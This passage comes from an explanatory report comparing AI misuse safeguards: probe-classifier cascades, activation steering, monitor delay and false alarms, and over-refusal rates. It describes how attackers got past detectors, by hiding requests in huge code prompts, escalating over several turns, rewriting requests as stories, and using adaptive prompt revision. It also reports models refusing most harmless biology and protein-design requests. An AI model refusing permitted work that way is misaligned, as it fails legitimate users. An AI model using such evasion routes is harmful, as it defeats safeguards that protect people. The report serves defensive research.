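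Combining the scores helps only if the two detectors make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's ranking of attacks differed more from the large classifier's than the small classifier's did. Averaging the probe with the large classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers, although all three were trained on similar data. The team chose the weights for each pair on the same attacks it used to measure success, which inflates the results a little. Equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and large classifier, so the choice of weights probably doesn't explain the gain.

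Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for a wider audience, attributes the gain to the probe and the classifier each picking up signals that the other can't. That may not hold for other tasks. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, compared a probe with a simple classifier that looks only at patterns of letters in the request. It found that both separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, and that the probe added nothing.

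The same study then tested the probe on 296 harmless requests about the same topics as the harmful ones, such as requests for fact-checking. The probe wrongly flagged 91% to 100% of them, so it seems to have learned to recognise the topic rather than the harm. After retraining on requests of this kind, it caught at least 98.4% of the harmful cases at a 5% false alarm rate, but so did the letter-pattern classifier.

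### What the four designs cost and refused

Anthropic ran the final system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025 in "shadow" mode, in which classifiers score real conversations without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%. The table compares the final system with the earlier designs, including Anthropic's rebuilt version of the 2025 system, and gives compute relative to that rebuilt version.

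| System | Relative compute | Refusals on real traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The compute formula reproduces the last compute figure in the table. The two-stage cascade, listed at 27.8, uses 0.43 times as much compute as running its large classifier on everything, so running that classifier on everything would use 27.8 ÷ 0.43, or about 64. If the probe adds no compute and 5.5% of traffic goes to a classifier that uses as much compute as the large one, the total is 0.055 × 64 = 3.5.

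By the same arithmetic, the reduction from 150 to 3.5 has three parts. Newer models and better software cut the exchange classifier's compute from 150 to about 64, a factor of 2.3. Putting a small classifier in front of it cut compute by another factor of 2.3, and replacing that small classifier with a probe cut it by a further factor of nearly 8. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a threefold reduction to the newer classifier, which would make the final figure 2.8 instead of 3.5, so some of their inputs are probably rounded.

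Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model on Claude Opus 4 traffic. This is fairly close to the older figures, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% overhead is 0.8%.

Refusals fell by less than Anthropic's 87% figure suggests. That figure compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38-percentage-point rise measured for the original system in the 2025 sample of 5,000 conversations. The rebuilt version of the original system had a refusal rate of 0.073%, and the final rate is about a third lower than that. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The systems also protected different models at different times, which makes their rates harder to compare. Some of the refused requests were presumably harmful, so none of these figures is a pure false alarm rate.

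### How much more robust is the final system?

The vulnerability rates in the table fall from 0.0187 to 0.0051 per thousand attempts. This apparently large improvement is based on very small counts, so the next table gives a 95% interval for each rate, calculated with the exact Poisson method, which is standard for rare events.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per million | 95% interval |
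|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

All four intervals overlap. If the first and last systems were equally easy to break, chance would produce a gap at least this favourable to the last one about 15% of the time. Pooled, the three newer systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the old one, and chance would produce a gap at least this favourable to them between 4% and 5% of the time. This is moderate evidence that judging the prompt and reply together helped, but there is almost no evidence for ranking the three newer systems against each other.

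Even these intervals are too narrow if one successful attack led to others, because the calculation treats every discovery as independent. A skilled red-teamer who finds one weakness may well use it to find more.

Anthropic also changed the test between testing the exchange classifier and testing the two-stage cascade. It replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, paid more for universal attacks and less for narrower ones, and gave participants sample questions with marking schemes. These changes probably made the test harder for the later systems to withstand. But participants no longer had to spend credits on their attempts, which may have encouraged casual ones. Casual attempts lower the number of vulnerabilities per thousand even if the classifier is no better.

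No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours, but this is limited evidence that the final system is harder to break than the separate classifiers. Against the separate classifiers, participants found four attacks that got the model to answer every question with half the detail of an unguarded model. At the same rate per attempt, 198,000 attempts on the final system would be expected to produce about 1.1 such attacks, with about a one-in-three chance of producing none.

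Testing of the two-stage cascade is a reason for caution about bounty programmes in general. Paid participants found no attack that made the guarded model answer every question as fully as an unguarded model would, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, using substantial effort and automated tools.

The case for the cascade is much stronger on cost than on security. Anthropic made its classifiers more than 40 times cheaper to run than the exchange classifier, with no sign that they became easier to break, but it has not shown that the cheaper system is more secure.

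### Asking the large model only about uncertain cases

Anthropic's cascade escalates everything above a threshold. Google DeepMind tried a different rule for Gemini, its main language model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes that read prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and look for requests for help with cyberattacks. Their cascade has two thresholds:

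- At or below the lower threshold, the system treats the prompt as harmless.
- At or above the upper threshold, it treats the prompt as harmful.
- Between the two, it asks a language model, whose answer is final.

This avoids further checks on obvious attacks as well as obviously harmless prompts, but it makes some of the probe's false alarms final. In Anthropic's system, by contrast, a second detector contributes to every decision to refuse.

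To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start by sending every prompt to the language model. They then reassign prompts to the probe from either end of the score range, each time choosing the end that adds less error. Error can fall as they do this, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong. The best place to stop is at the thresholds with the lowest error.

"Error" here is a weighted average of three rates: false alarms on ordinary prompts (weight 50), missed attacks (weight 5), and false alarms on harmless questions about security (weight 2). One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as 10 points of missed attacks. The weights reflect how rare attacks are, but they mean that a system can have a low overall error while missing many attacks.

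On this measure the probe scored 2.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, scored 2.0%. A cascade of the two had a lower error rate than either and could beat Flash alone at about one fiftieth of its cost. Sending still more prompts to Flash made the results worse. Flash wrongly flagged 14% of short harmless security questions, twice the probe's rate, so it sometimes overturned the probe's correct decisions.

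Kramár and colleagues report that the lowest-error cascade sends about 8% of cases to Flash, but an appendix gives about 3%. By the cost formula, the cascade would cost about one twelfth as much as Flash at 8% and about one thirty-third as much at 3%. The one-fiftieth figure may describe a cheaper setting that only just beats Flash, or the prompts that reach Flash may be shorter than average.

The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings. The results support the claim that a cascade can do about as well as Flash for much less money, but they don't establish that it does better.

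### Where probes failed

Long prompts exposed a serious weakness in simple probes. Kramár and colleagues hid short harmful requests in large amounts of code, making prompts of up to about a million tokens. When a probe averages its score over the whole prompt, a short harmful request barely changes the result. For example, if 100 tokens score 10 and 900,000 score −1, the average is still about −1.

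Taking the highest score instead solves this problem, but a million harmless tokens then give the probe a million chances to fire by mistake. The table shows both failures. An attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight when averaging.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
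| Attention probe, weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, highest 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% |

For their cascade, Kramár and colleagues chose a probe that averages within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It was the best compromise that didn't require long training examples. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much.

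Anthropic uses smoothing for similar reasons, but Cunningham and colleagues cut the exchanges in their probe tests to 20,000 tokens. Their 1.4% figure therefore doesn't show how that probe would perform on prompts as long as those on which the simple Gemini probes failed.

Other attacks got past every practical detector in the study. On jailbreaks that were already public, the chosen probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%. On conversations that became malicious over several turns, the probe missed 26% and Flash 14%. Both did worst on attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, where the probe missed 42% and Flash 21%. Kramár and colleagues suspect that some of their labels are wrong, which would explain some of the misses, but they state that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

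Google DeepMind has used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini. The probes make it practical to check every prompt, but a determined attacker still has a good chance of getting past them.

### Other ways to spend computation on hard cases

McKenzie and colleagues also send only uncertain cases to a second detector, but they define uncertainty differently. Their system ranks conversations by probe score, takes a fixed share from around the middle of the ranking, and averages the probe's score for each with a language model's. It matched several language-model monitors with a half to a third of the compute. One monitor did as well reading only the 40% of cases nearest the middle as reading all of them. Adding the probe did not make the strongest monitor, a 70-billion-parameter model, more accurate, but a cascade came close to that monitor's accuracy with much less compute.

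Their rule probably wouldn't transfer directly to a commercial chatbot. Half of the conversations in their test sets were high-stakes, so the uncertain cases were in the middle of the ranking. If only 0.2% of traffic is harmful, the middle consists almost entirely of ordinary conversations, and the uncertain cases are near the top. Fixed thresholds like those used for Gemini avoid this problem because they depend on a conversation's score rather than its rank.

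In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) built the cascade into the probe. Their truncated polynomial classifier starts with an ordinary linear probe. It can then add terms one at a time, the first depending on pairs of activations, the next on groups of three, and so on up to groups of five. After each term, it converts the score into a probability of harm and stops if that probability is low or high enough. With a cut-off of 0.1, it stops below 10% or above 90%.

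For this to work, the probe has to classify reliably at every stage, so Oldfield and colleagues train one term at a time and freeze the earlier ones. When they trained all the terms together, the full classifier worked but versions with fewer terms were unreliable.

The adaptive version performed about as well as the full classifier while using only slightly more computation than a linear probe. But the full classifier was only slightly better than the probe. Across four language models, it raised the F1 score, which combines the hit rate with the share of alarms that are genuine, by 0.04 to 1.35 points out of 100. On the best layer of Gemma 3, one of the four models, the full classifier scored 98.3 on data resembling its training examples and 88.9 on the test set, so unfamiliar prompts affected the score much more than the extra terms did.

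A linear probe already uses so little compute that a more efficient replacement would save almost nothing directly. A better probe would save compute mainly by escalating fewer cases. If a better probe reduced Anthropic's escalation rate from 5.5% to 4%, the relative compute of the whole system would fall from 3.5 to about 2.6. Oldfield and colleagues suggest adding a language model as a final stage, but they have not tested this.

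## Should a model's internal activity be steered all the time or only on a signal?

Steering changes a model's internal activity while the model runs, whereas an activation probe only reads it. An operator can apply the same change to every output or only when a detector fires, so steering allows a more direct comparison of always-on and triggered layers than most safeguards do.

In experiments on small open models, constant steering towards refusal stops nearly all harmful answers but makes the model much less useful for ordinary work. Steering only on a trigger can restore most of that usefulness, but it loses some protection. The best results so far come from steering that is always on but varies in strength with the evidence of harm.

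### How steering works

A model's activations at one layer are also called its hidden state. Steering adds another list of numbers of the same length, the steering vector:

h′ = h + α × v

Here *h* is the hidden state, *v* is the steering vector and α is the strength. If α is too small, the model's behaviour hardly changes, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent.

Researchers usually find *v* by comparing hidden states from examples that show a behaviour with those from examples that don't. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) took 100 ordinary instructions, such as "Explain dark matter", and attached typical openings of either a refusal or a helpful answer. They then extracted the direction that best separated the two groups.

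The instructions in both groups were harmless, so the resulting vector represents refusal and carries little or no information about harm. Adding it to every hidden state makes the model more likely to refuse whatever the user asks.

### Adding a condition

Lee and colleagues' method, Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), uses a second vector to decide when to add the first. It works in three steps:

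1. Before deployment, compare hidden states from harmful and harmless prompts to obtain a "condition vector".
2. When a prompt arrives, measure how closely its hidden state at one chosen layer aligns with the condition vector.
3. If this similarity crosses a threshold, add the refusal vector while the model writes its whole reply.

In the formula, this puts a switch *g* in front of the steering term:

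h′ = h + g × α × v

The switch is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones at some layers and lower at others, so Lee and colleagues searched for the layer, threshold and direction of comparison (above or below) that best separated their training prompts. For Hermes 2 Pro, one of their models, the switch turns on when the similarity at layer 7 falls below 0.048.

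They tested seven models on 450 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model refused.

| Model | Harmful: no steering | Harmful: constant | Harmful: conditional | Harmless: no steering | Harmless: constant | Harmless: conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
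| OLMo 7B | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |

Constant steering made most of these models refuse nearly everything. When steering was applied only if a condition was met, the models' refusal rates on harmless requests stayed within seven percentage points of the unsteered rates, but six of the seven models refused harmful requests less often than under constant steering, by 7 to 16 points.

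These figures also give a rough hit rate for the trigger. On Hermes 2 Pro, constant steering raised the refusal rate on harmful prompts by 78.7 points, and conditional steering raised it by 64.0, or 81% as much. If the trigger's misses are unrelated to the model's own refusals, its hit rate is about 81%. The same calculation on the harmless prompts gives a false alarm rate of about 1.5%. If 0.2% of traffic were harmful, about one alarm in ten would come from a harmful prompt.

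This trigger would probably perform worse on real traffic. The harmful test prompts came from a collection called Sorry-Bench, and the harmful training prompts were machine-written variations on prompts from the same collection. The harmless prompts in both training and testing came from another collection, Alpaca. The trigger may therefore have partly learned to tell the two collections apart.

### Steering every input, but hardly changing harmless ones

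*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that CAST could fail badly on other kinds of prompt. Three models that solved 79% to 96% of a set of school-level maths problems without CAST solved none with it running. The trigger had apparently misclassified the problems as malicious requests, with a false alarm rate close to 100%.

AlphaSteer has no on-off trigger. It calculates a separate steering vector for every input:

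h′ = h + λ × Δ × h

The strength λ is fixed, and Δ is a matrix that turns the hidden state into a steering vector. Sheng and colleagues first found directions in which the hidden states of harmless prompts have almost no component, called the null space, and restricted Δ to respond only to those directions. Within that limit, they chose the Δ that best turned the hidden states of harmful prompts into the refusal vector.

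As a simplified example, suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, and that harmless prompts produce (5, 0) and harmful ones produce (5, 2). A suitable matrix multiplies the refusal vector by half of the second number and does not use the first. Harmless prompts then get no steering, harmful ones get the full refusal vector, and an ambiguous prompt at (5, 1) gets half of it.

The next table covers Qwen2.5-7B. The first column averages results across seven published types of jailbreak, and the second is for harmless questions that look dangerous.

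| Steering | Attacks resisted | Borderline harmless questions answered | School maths solved | Competition maths solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 97.2% | 96% | 67% |
| Constant refusal vector | 100.0% | 71.6% | 1% | 2% |
| CAST | 67.3% | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95% | 65% |

AlphaSteer kept almost all of the protection of constant steering and lost very little usefulness. With it, the other two models resisted about 92% and 98% of attacks. CAST also missed whole categories of attack. Qwen2.5-7B resisted 25% of the prompts from one well-known jailbreak with or without CAST, so the trigger probably never fired on them.

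AlphaSteer can still miss attacks, even though it has no threshold. If somebody disguised a harmful request so well that its hidden state was (5, 0) in the simplified example, the matrix would produce no steering. Like a detector, the method depends on harmful and harmless requests producing different activity.

### Scaling the strength with the evidence

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2025) lets the switch *g* take any value between 0 and 1. At each steered layer, a small classifier estimates how closely the current token's activity resembles unwanted text, and that probability becomes *g*. A token that scores 0.02 receives 2% of the normal steering. One that scores 0.75 receives 75%, whereas with a hard threshold of 0.8 it would receive none.

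They tested this on toxic language, training with only 32 toxic sentences and 64 harmless ones. To compare methods fairly, they chose the strength that gave the lowest toxicity within fixed limits on damage to the model. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, could rise by at most 5%, and the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, could fall by at most 3%. The table shows the percentage of toxic replies.

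| Steering | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Constant | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |
| Graded | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |

The constant and graded rows use the same type of steering vector, so comparing them shows the effect of scaling most directly. Scaling helped because harmless text received little steering, which left room in the damage budget to steer toxic text more strongly.

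CAST did worse than constant steering on Gemma 2. It left the model's perplexity and exam score almost unchanged, which suggests that it rarely fired. It also left the larger Qwen model's exam score intact, in contrast to the maths failures in the AlphaSteer tests. How well a hard trigger works seems to depend heavily on the model and the examples used to set it up.

A graded design also fails less severely. If the classifier learns nothing useful, its scores hover around 0.5 and the model still receives about half-strength steering everywhere, whereas a hard trigger with the same scores might never fire.

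Some ways of scaling the steering don't suit safety. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) describes steering that weakens when the model's internal activity already matches the desired behaviour, which avoids unnecessary changes. The steering also weakens, and eventually stops, as prompts become less like the examples used to build the method. This protects the model's answers to unfamiliar harmless questions, but a new kind of attack could receive the least steering.

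### Choosing which numbers to change

Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, apply the same idea to the individual numbers in a hidden state. Ordinary steering changes all of them, including many that have nothing to do with the unwanted behaviour. GAPS adds two checks to an existing method:

- Before deployment, it keeps only the numbers whose values reliably differ between wanted and unwanted text.
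- As the model writes, it changes one of these numbers only if its current value is more typical of unwanted text.

On Gemma-3 4B, 6.52% of replies were toxic without steering. The graded method alone reduced this to 3.52%, and adding GAPS reduced it to 0.48% within the same damage budget. Adding GAPS to CAST on that model lowered the toxic share from 3.70% to 2.14%. On Qwen-3 1.7B, adding GAPS produced smaller reductions, from 4.06% to 2.32% with the graded method and from 3.56% to 2.12% with CAST.

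The second check accounted for most of the reduction in toxicity. On Gemma-3, it cut toxicity to 1.26% even without the first. But it assumes that wanted and unwanted text are equally likely. If only 0.2% of text were toxic, the evidence from a number would have to favour toxicity by 499 to 1 before changing that number was more likely to be right than wrong. Fereidouni and colleagues suggest a more cautious setting for mostly harmless traffic, but they have not tested how much it would reduce protection.

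### Checking again as the model writes

CAST checks only the prompt, so it cannot intervene if the reply becomes dangerous later. *SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which protects models that accept both images and text, checks before every token. It uses a safety adapter instead of a steering vector. The adapter is a small set of extra weights that also changes the model's internal activity and can be switched on or off.

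A detector reads the final layer and estimates whether the reply is about to become unsafe. If the estimate exceeds 0.8, the adapter turns on from the next token and stays on for eight tokens. Each new alarm restarts the count. Ma and colleagues trained the adapter on replies cut off just before they became harmful, each followed by a short change of direction and a safe ending, so it learned to redirect answers that had started badly.

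They also ran the same adapter all the time, and compared both versions with a model given further safety training through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones. The table gives scores out of 100 for Qwen3.5-9B. The borderline test penalises both unsafe answers and needless refusals.

| Version | Safe replies to harmful requests | Borderline requests handled correctly | Average of five safety tests | Average of three general tests |
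|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.5 | 90.5 | 86.6 | 67.9 |
| Triggered adapter | 99.3 | 90.5 | 88.9 | 67.6 |
| Always-on adapter | 100.0 | 81.3 | 89.4 | 60.4 |
| DPO training | 100.0 | 86.9 | 88.9 | 45.0 |

The always-on adapter eliminated unsafe replies to harmful requests, while the triggered adapter left 0.75%. But the triggered adapter avoided the always-on adapter's seven-point fall in general ability and nine-point fall on borderline requests. On the three other models tested, the always-on adapter also reduced general ability by 5 to 16 points, while the triggered adapter's effect ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 1.2.

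The safety averages are less informative because they combine harm prevented with needless refusals. On the two smallest models, the triggered adapter had the better average even though the always-on version gave fewer unsafe replies to harmful requests. An operator worried about catastrophic misuse would weigh unsafe replies against needless refusals differently from one running a homework helper.

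Ma and colleagues judged that between 3.87% and 7.95% of the adapter's first activations were false alarms. These are shares of alarms, not of harmless conversations, and they would probably be much higher in ordinary traffic than in these safety tests.

The detector seems to respond to more than a dangerous topic. Ma and colleagues tested it on safe and unsafe replies to the same prompts, which a detector based on topic alone could not have separated. It flagged 92% of the unsafe replies, and 88.5% of the replies it flagged were unsafe.

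### What else steering changes

Steering one behaviour often changes others. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured this for 67 behaviours on three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They steered towards one behaviour at a time, applied the steering vector at every token, and had another language model score the replies for all 67 behaviours.

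Steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others, with side effects in 33% to 50% of the tested pairs. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for steering in a random direction. Much of the variation came from replies becoming more or less elaborate. The number of side effects varied widely. On the smallest model, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, compared with nine for steering towards detecting harmful intent.

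Side effects are hard to predict from the steering vectors. Similarity between two vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Steering the smallest model to be thorough made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it to admit uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with a clear effect in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. Ong and colleagues built a forecast from unsteered text that correctly predicted the direction of 68% to 78% of the effects it ranked as largest, so it could help an operator decide what to test.

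Steering can have side effects that a safety team might not think to check for. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three models to make fewer false statements. The steering also shifted the political opinions the models agreed with, by up to 25% to the right on one model and 28% to the left on another.

Checking that the text still reads well would miss most of this, because a steered model can give different advice while writing almost as fluently as before. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), steering lowered the average fluency score only from 4.16 to about 4.0.

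These measurements strengthen the case against constant steering, because every user would experience the side effects. A trigger limits the side effects to flagged conversations, and graded steering should keep them small where there is little evidence of harm. Both approaches still leave side effects in conversations steered at full strength.

### How safety training compares

Safety training also acts on every output, but it teaches the model to respond differently to different requests. This makes it more like AlphaSteer, which is always on but has an effect that depends on the input, than like a constant refusal vector, which pushes every answer in the same direction.

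Safety training can be about as selective as a good trigger, judging by a rough comparison on Lee and colleagues' test prompts. Llama 2 Chat 13B, which had extensive safety training, refused 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones without any steering. With conditional steering, models with weaker defences refused between 70% and 91% of harmful prompts and between 2% and 7% of harmless ones. Steering may add less to a model that already refuses well. Qwen 1.5 32B refused 81% of harmful prompts before steering, and conditional steering raised that by only six percentage points.

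OpenAI's "safe completions", introduced with GPT-5, make the effect of training more gradual. Older safety training mostly taught models to choose between answering and refusing. Safe completions teach a model to give the most helpful answer that its safety rules allow. For example, the model can answer a question about dual-use biology with a general explanation but no laboratory instructions. A user whose intentions are unclear still gets something useful, so a mistaken suspicion does less harm than it would if the model refused.

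The DPO model's poor general scores in the SafeRI tests show how much damage narrow safety training can do, but they are weaker evidence about safety training in general. The model received a single round of training aimed at safety, whereas commercial developers usually mix safety examples with much other material.

An operator can change the strength or threshold of steering immediately, without the further training needed to change what a model has learned. This makes steering attractive as an addition to safety training, but *From Weights to Activations* (2026) lists the interaction between the two as an open problem, because steering could bypass or conflict with safe behaviour that the model learned earlier.

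### Larger models and determined attackers

The largest model in these comparisons of constant and conditional steering has 32 billion parameters. None of the studies covers a frontier model, although Anthropic had planned to use steering on a small share of traffic to one, Claude Fable 5. Sheng and colleagues say they do not know whether AlphaSteer works on large reasoning models. Such models write out long chains of thought before answering, which gives steering more text to disrupt and more chances to act.

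Another gap in the evidence for graded steering is that most of it concerns toxicity. Toxicity comes in degrees, so half-strength steering can make a reply somewhat less toxic, but refusal is closer to all or nothing. A model steered at 30% of the normal strength may still answer a disguised request for weapon instructions in full. AlphaSteer's results suggest that input-dependent steering can work for refusal, but all seven types of attack in its tests existed before the defence did.

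The SafeRI adapter worked well on fixed test sets but provided almost no protection against a more persistent attacker. Ma and colleagues tested it with an automated attack that revises its prompts after each failure. After ten attempts, the attack succeeded on about a quarter of harmful requests whether or not SafeRI was running.

*CounterSteer* (2026) describes a steering defence against instructions hidden in the material that a model reads. In one test, the simulated attacker knew the exact steering vector and its strength, and used a type of attack that sometimes gets past the defence. Only one of 52 optimised attempts succeeded, and that one had also worked without optimisation. The researchers do not claim that the defence withstands such an attacker. Their attack tried to make the model act at a point in its output where none of 306 real compromises had occurred, so it may have failed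 because it targeted the wrong point.

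## What do delay, false alarms and interruptions cost?

Steering lowers output quality somewhat but adds almost no delay. Most other triggered layers make people wait while a detector runs, and they sometimes block a harmless request or stop a task that was going well. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so these problems fall almost entirely on people doing nothing wrong.

### Why average delay is misleading

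For a two-stage cascade,

average added delay = first-stage time + q × second-stage time

where *q* is again the share of traffic that the first stage escalates. Suppose the first check takes 10 milliseconds and escalates 2% of requests to a check that takes 2 seconds. The average is 10 + 0.02 × 2,000 = 50 milliseconds, which nobody would notice. But no request actually waits 50 milliseconds. Out of every 100 requests, 98 wait 10 milliseconds and two wait just over 2 seconds. An agent that makes 50 tool calls has a 64% chance of at least one long wait if escalations are independent, though in practice they cluster, as false alarms do.

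*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) measured this for a monitor that screens agents' tool calls before they run. A small classifier takes about 4 milliseconds to label each call safe, warning or critical. A language model, the judge, then reads the conversation behind each critical call and decides whether the user's request justified it. The table covers 10,007 calls, and its last column is calculated from the delay formula.

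| Monitor | Harmful calls caught | False alarm rate | Calls escalated | Average delay | Delay per escalated call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 0% | 4 ms | none |
| Qwen3.5-2B judges critical calls | 100% | 1.73% | 42.9% | 520 ms | 1.2 s |
| Qwen3.5-2B judges critical and warning calls | 100% | 4.45% | 63.2% | 764 ms | 1.2 s |
| gpt-5-nano judges critical calls | 100% | 0.67% | 42.9% | 1,990 ms | 4.6 s |
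| Qwen3.5-0.8B judges critical calls | 99.94% | 0.73% | 42.9% | 658 ms | 1.5 s |

Adding the Qwen3.5-2B judge removes about nine in ten false alarms and raises the average delay from 4 to 520 milliseconds. The average would be lower in ordinary use, where a smaller share of calls would be harmful than the roughly one-third in the test. If nearly all calls were harmless, the classifier would escalate about 16% of them and the average would be about 200 milliseconds, though each escalated call would still take 1.2 seconds.

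Escalating more calls made the monitor worse. The classifier had already marked every harmful call as critical, so sending warnings to the judge could only add false alarms. The smallest judge cleared two harmful calls that the classifier had caught, which is the usual drawback of requiring two detectors to agree. All the harmful calls contained the same command, so the 100% hit rates are weak evidence about other attacks.

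Even a 1.73% false alarm rate is high for an agent. If errors are independent, an agent that makes 50 harmless calls has about a 58% chance of triggering at least one false alarm.

### When the check runs

An operator can hide much of the delay by choosing when to run the check, but each choice lets different harm escape.

| Timing | Delay the user notices | Harm that can escape |
|---|---|---|
| On the prompt, before the model starts | The whole check | Harm that appears only in the reply |
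| On the finished reply, before the user sees it | The time to write the reply, plus the check | Only what the detector misses |
| During streaming, as the text appears | Little or none | Text the user has read before the detector fires |
| In parallel with the model's work | Only the time by which the check outlasts the work | Anything the system releases before the check ends |
| Afterwards | None | The first harm in full, though the operator can prevent repeats |

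A model that writes 50 tokens a second takes 20 seconds to write a 1,000-token reply, which is a long wait if the user sees nothing until it is finished. Streaming the reply but always holding back the latest 50 tokens delays the start by only one second and gives the detector 50 tokens in which to recognise harm before the user reads it. This works well for harm that needs a long answer, such as a laboratory procedure, because cutting the answer off removes most of its value, but it works badly for a stolen password, which may be only a few tokens long.

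Actions are harder to undo than text. A system can let an agent read a public web page while a check is still running, because it can discard the page later. It can't take back a sent email or restore a deleted file that had no backup. The check therefore has to finish, however long it takes, before the agent does anything the system can't reverse.

Checks that run afterwards can be much slower and compare many conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists real-time probes and offline monitoring among its production safeguards.

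### How often do systems refuse harmless requests?

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request. It can come from an always-on layer, such as training, or from a triggered one. Published rates vary widely because they cover different layers and subjects.

Anthropic tested its models on harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, in seven languages and without the production classifiers. Fable 5.1 refused none of them without a system prompt and 0.34% on claude.ai, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. The same instructions cut its unsafe replies to harmful prompts from 5.33% to 0.47%, so for this model the system prompt is an always-on layer that adds few false alarms. The instructions had a smaller effect on Claude Opus 5's unsafe replies, which fell from 3.66% to 1.46%, while its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.09% to 0.47%.

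The classifiers also cause more refusals for users. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers to block some harmless requests, though they block fewer than Fable 5's did at launch. Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards, so comparing the two shows how the classifiers affect performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work done through typed commands, even though the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

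Specialists can be refused far more often than the average user. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions outside testers gave it. Anthropic later cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on protein design. It contains 47 sets of three prompts. The prompts in each set ask for the same task but with different targets, which are a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, and a tightly regulated toxin or pathogen. It also includes 15 plainly harmful prompts that any careful model should refuse. The table shows the percentage of prompts that seven of the 19 models each refused in May 2026.

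| Model | Harmless target | Regulated target | Plainly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5 | 95.3 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 87.7 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8 | 17.0 | 96.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0 | 81.7 | 100.0 |
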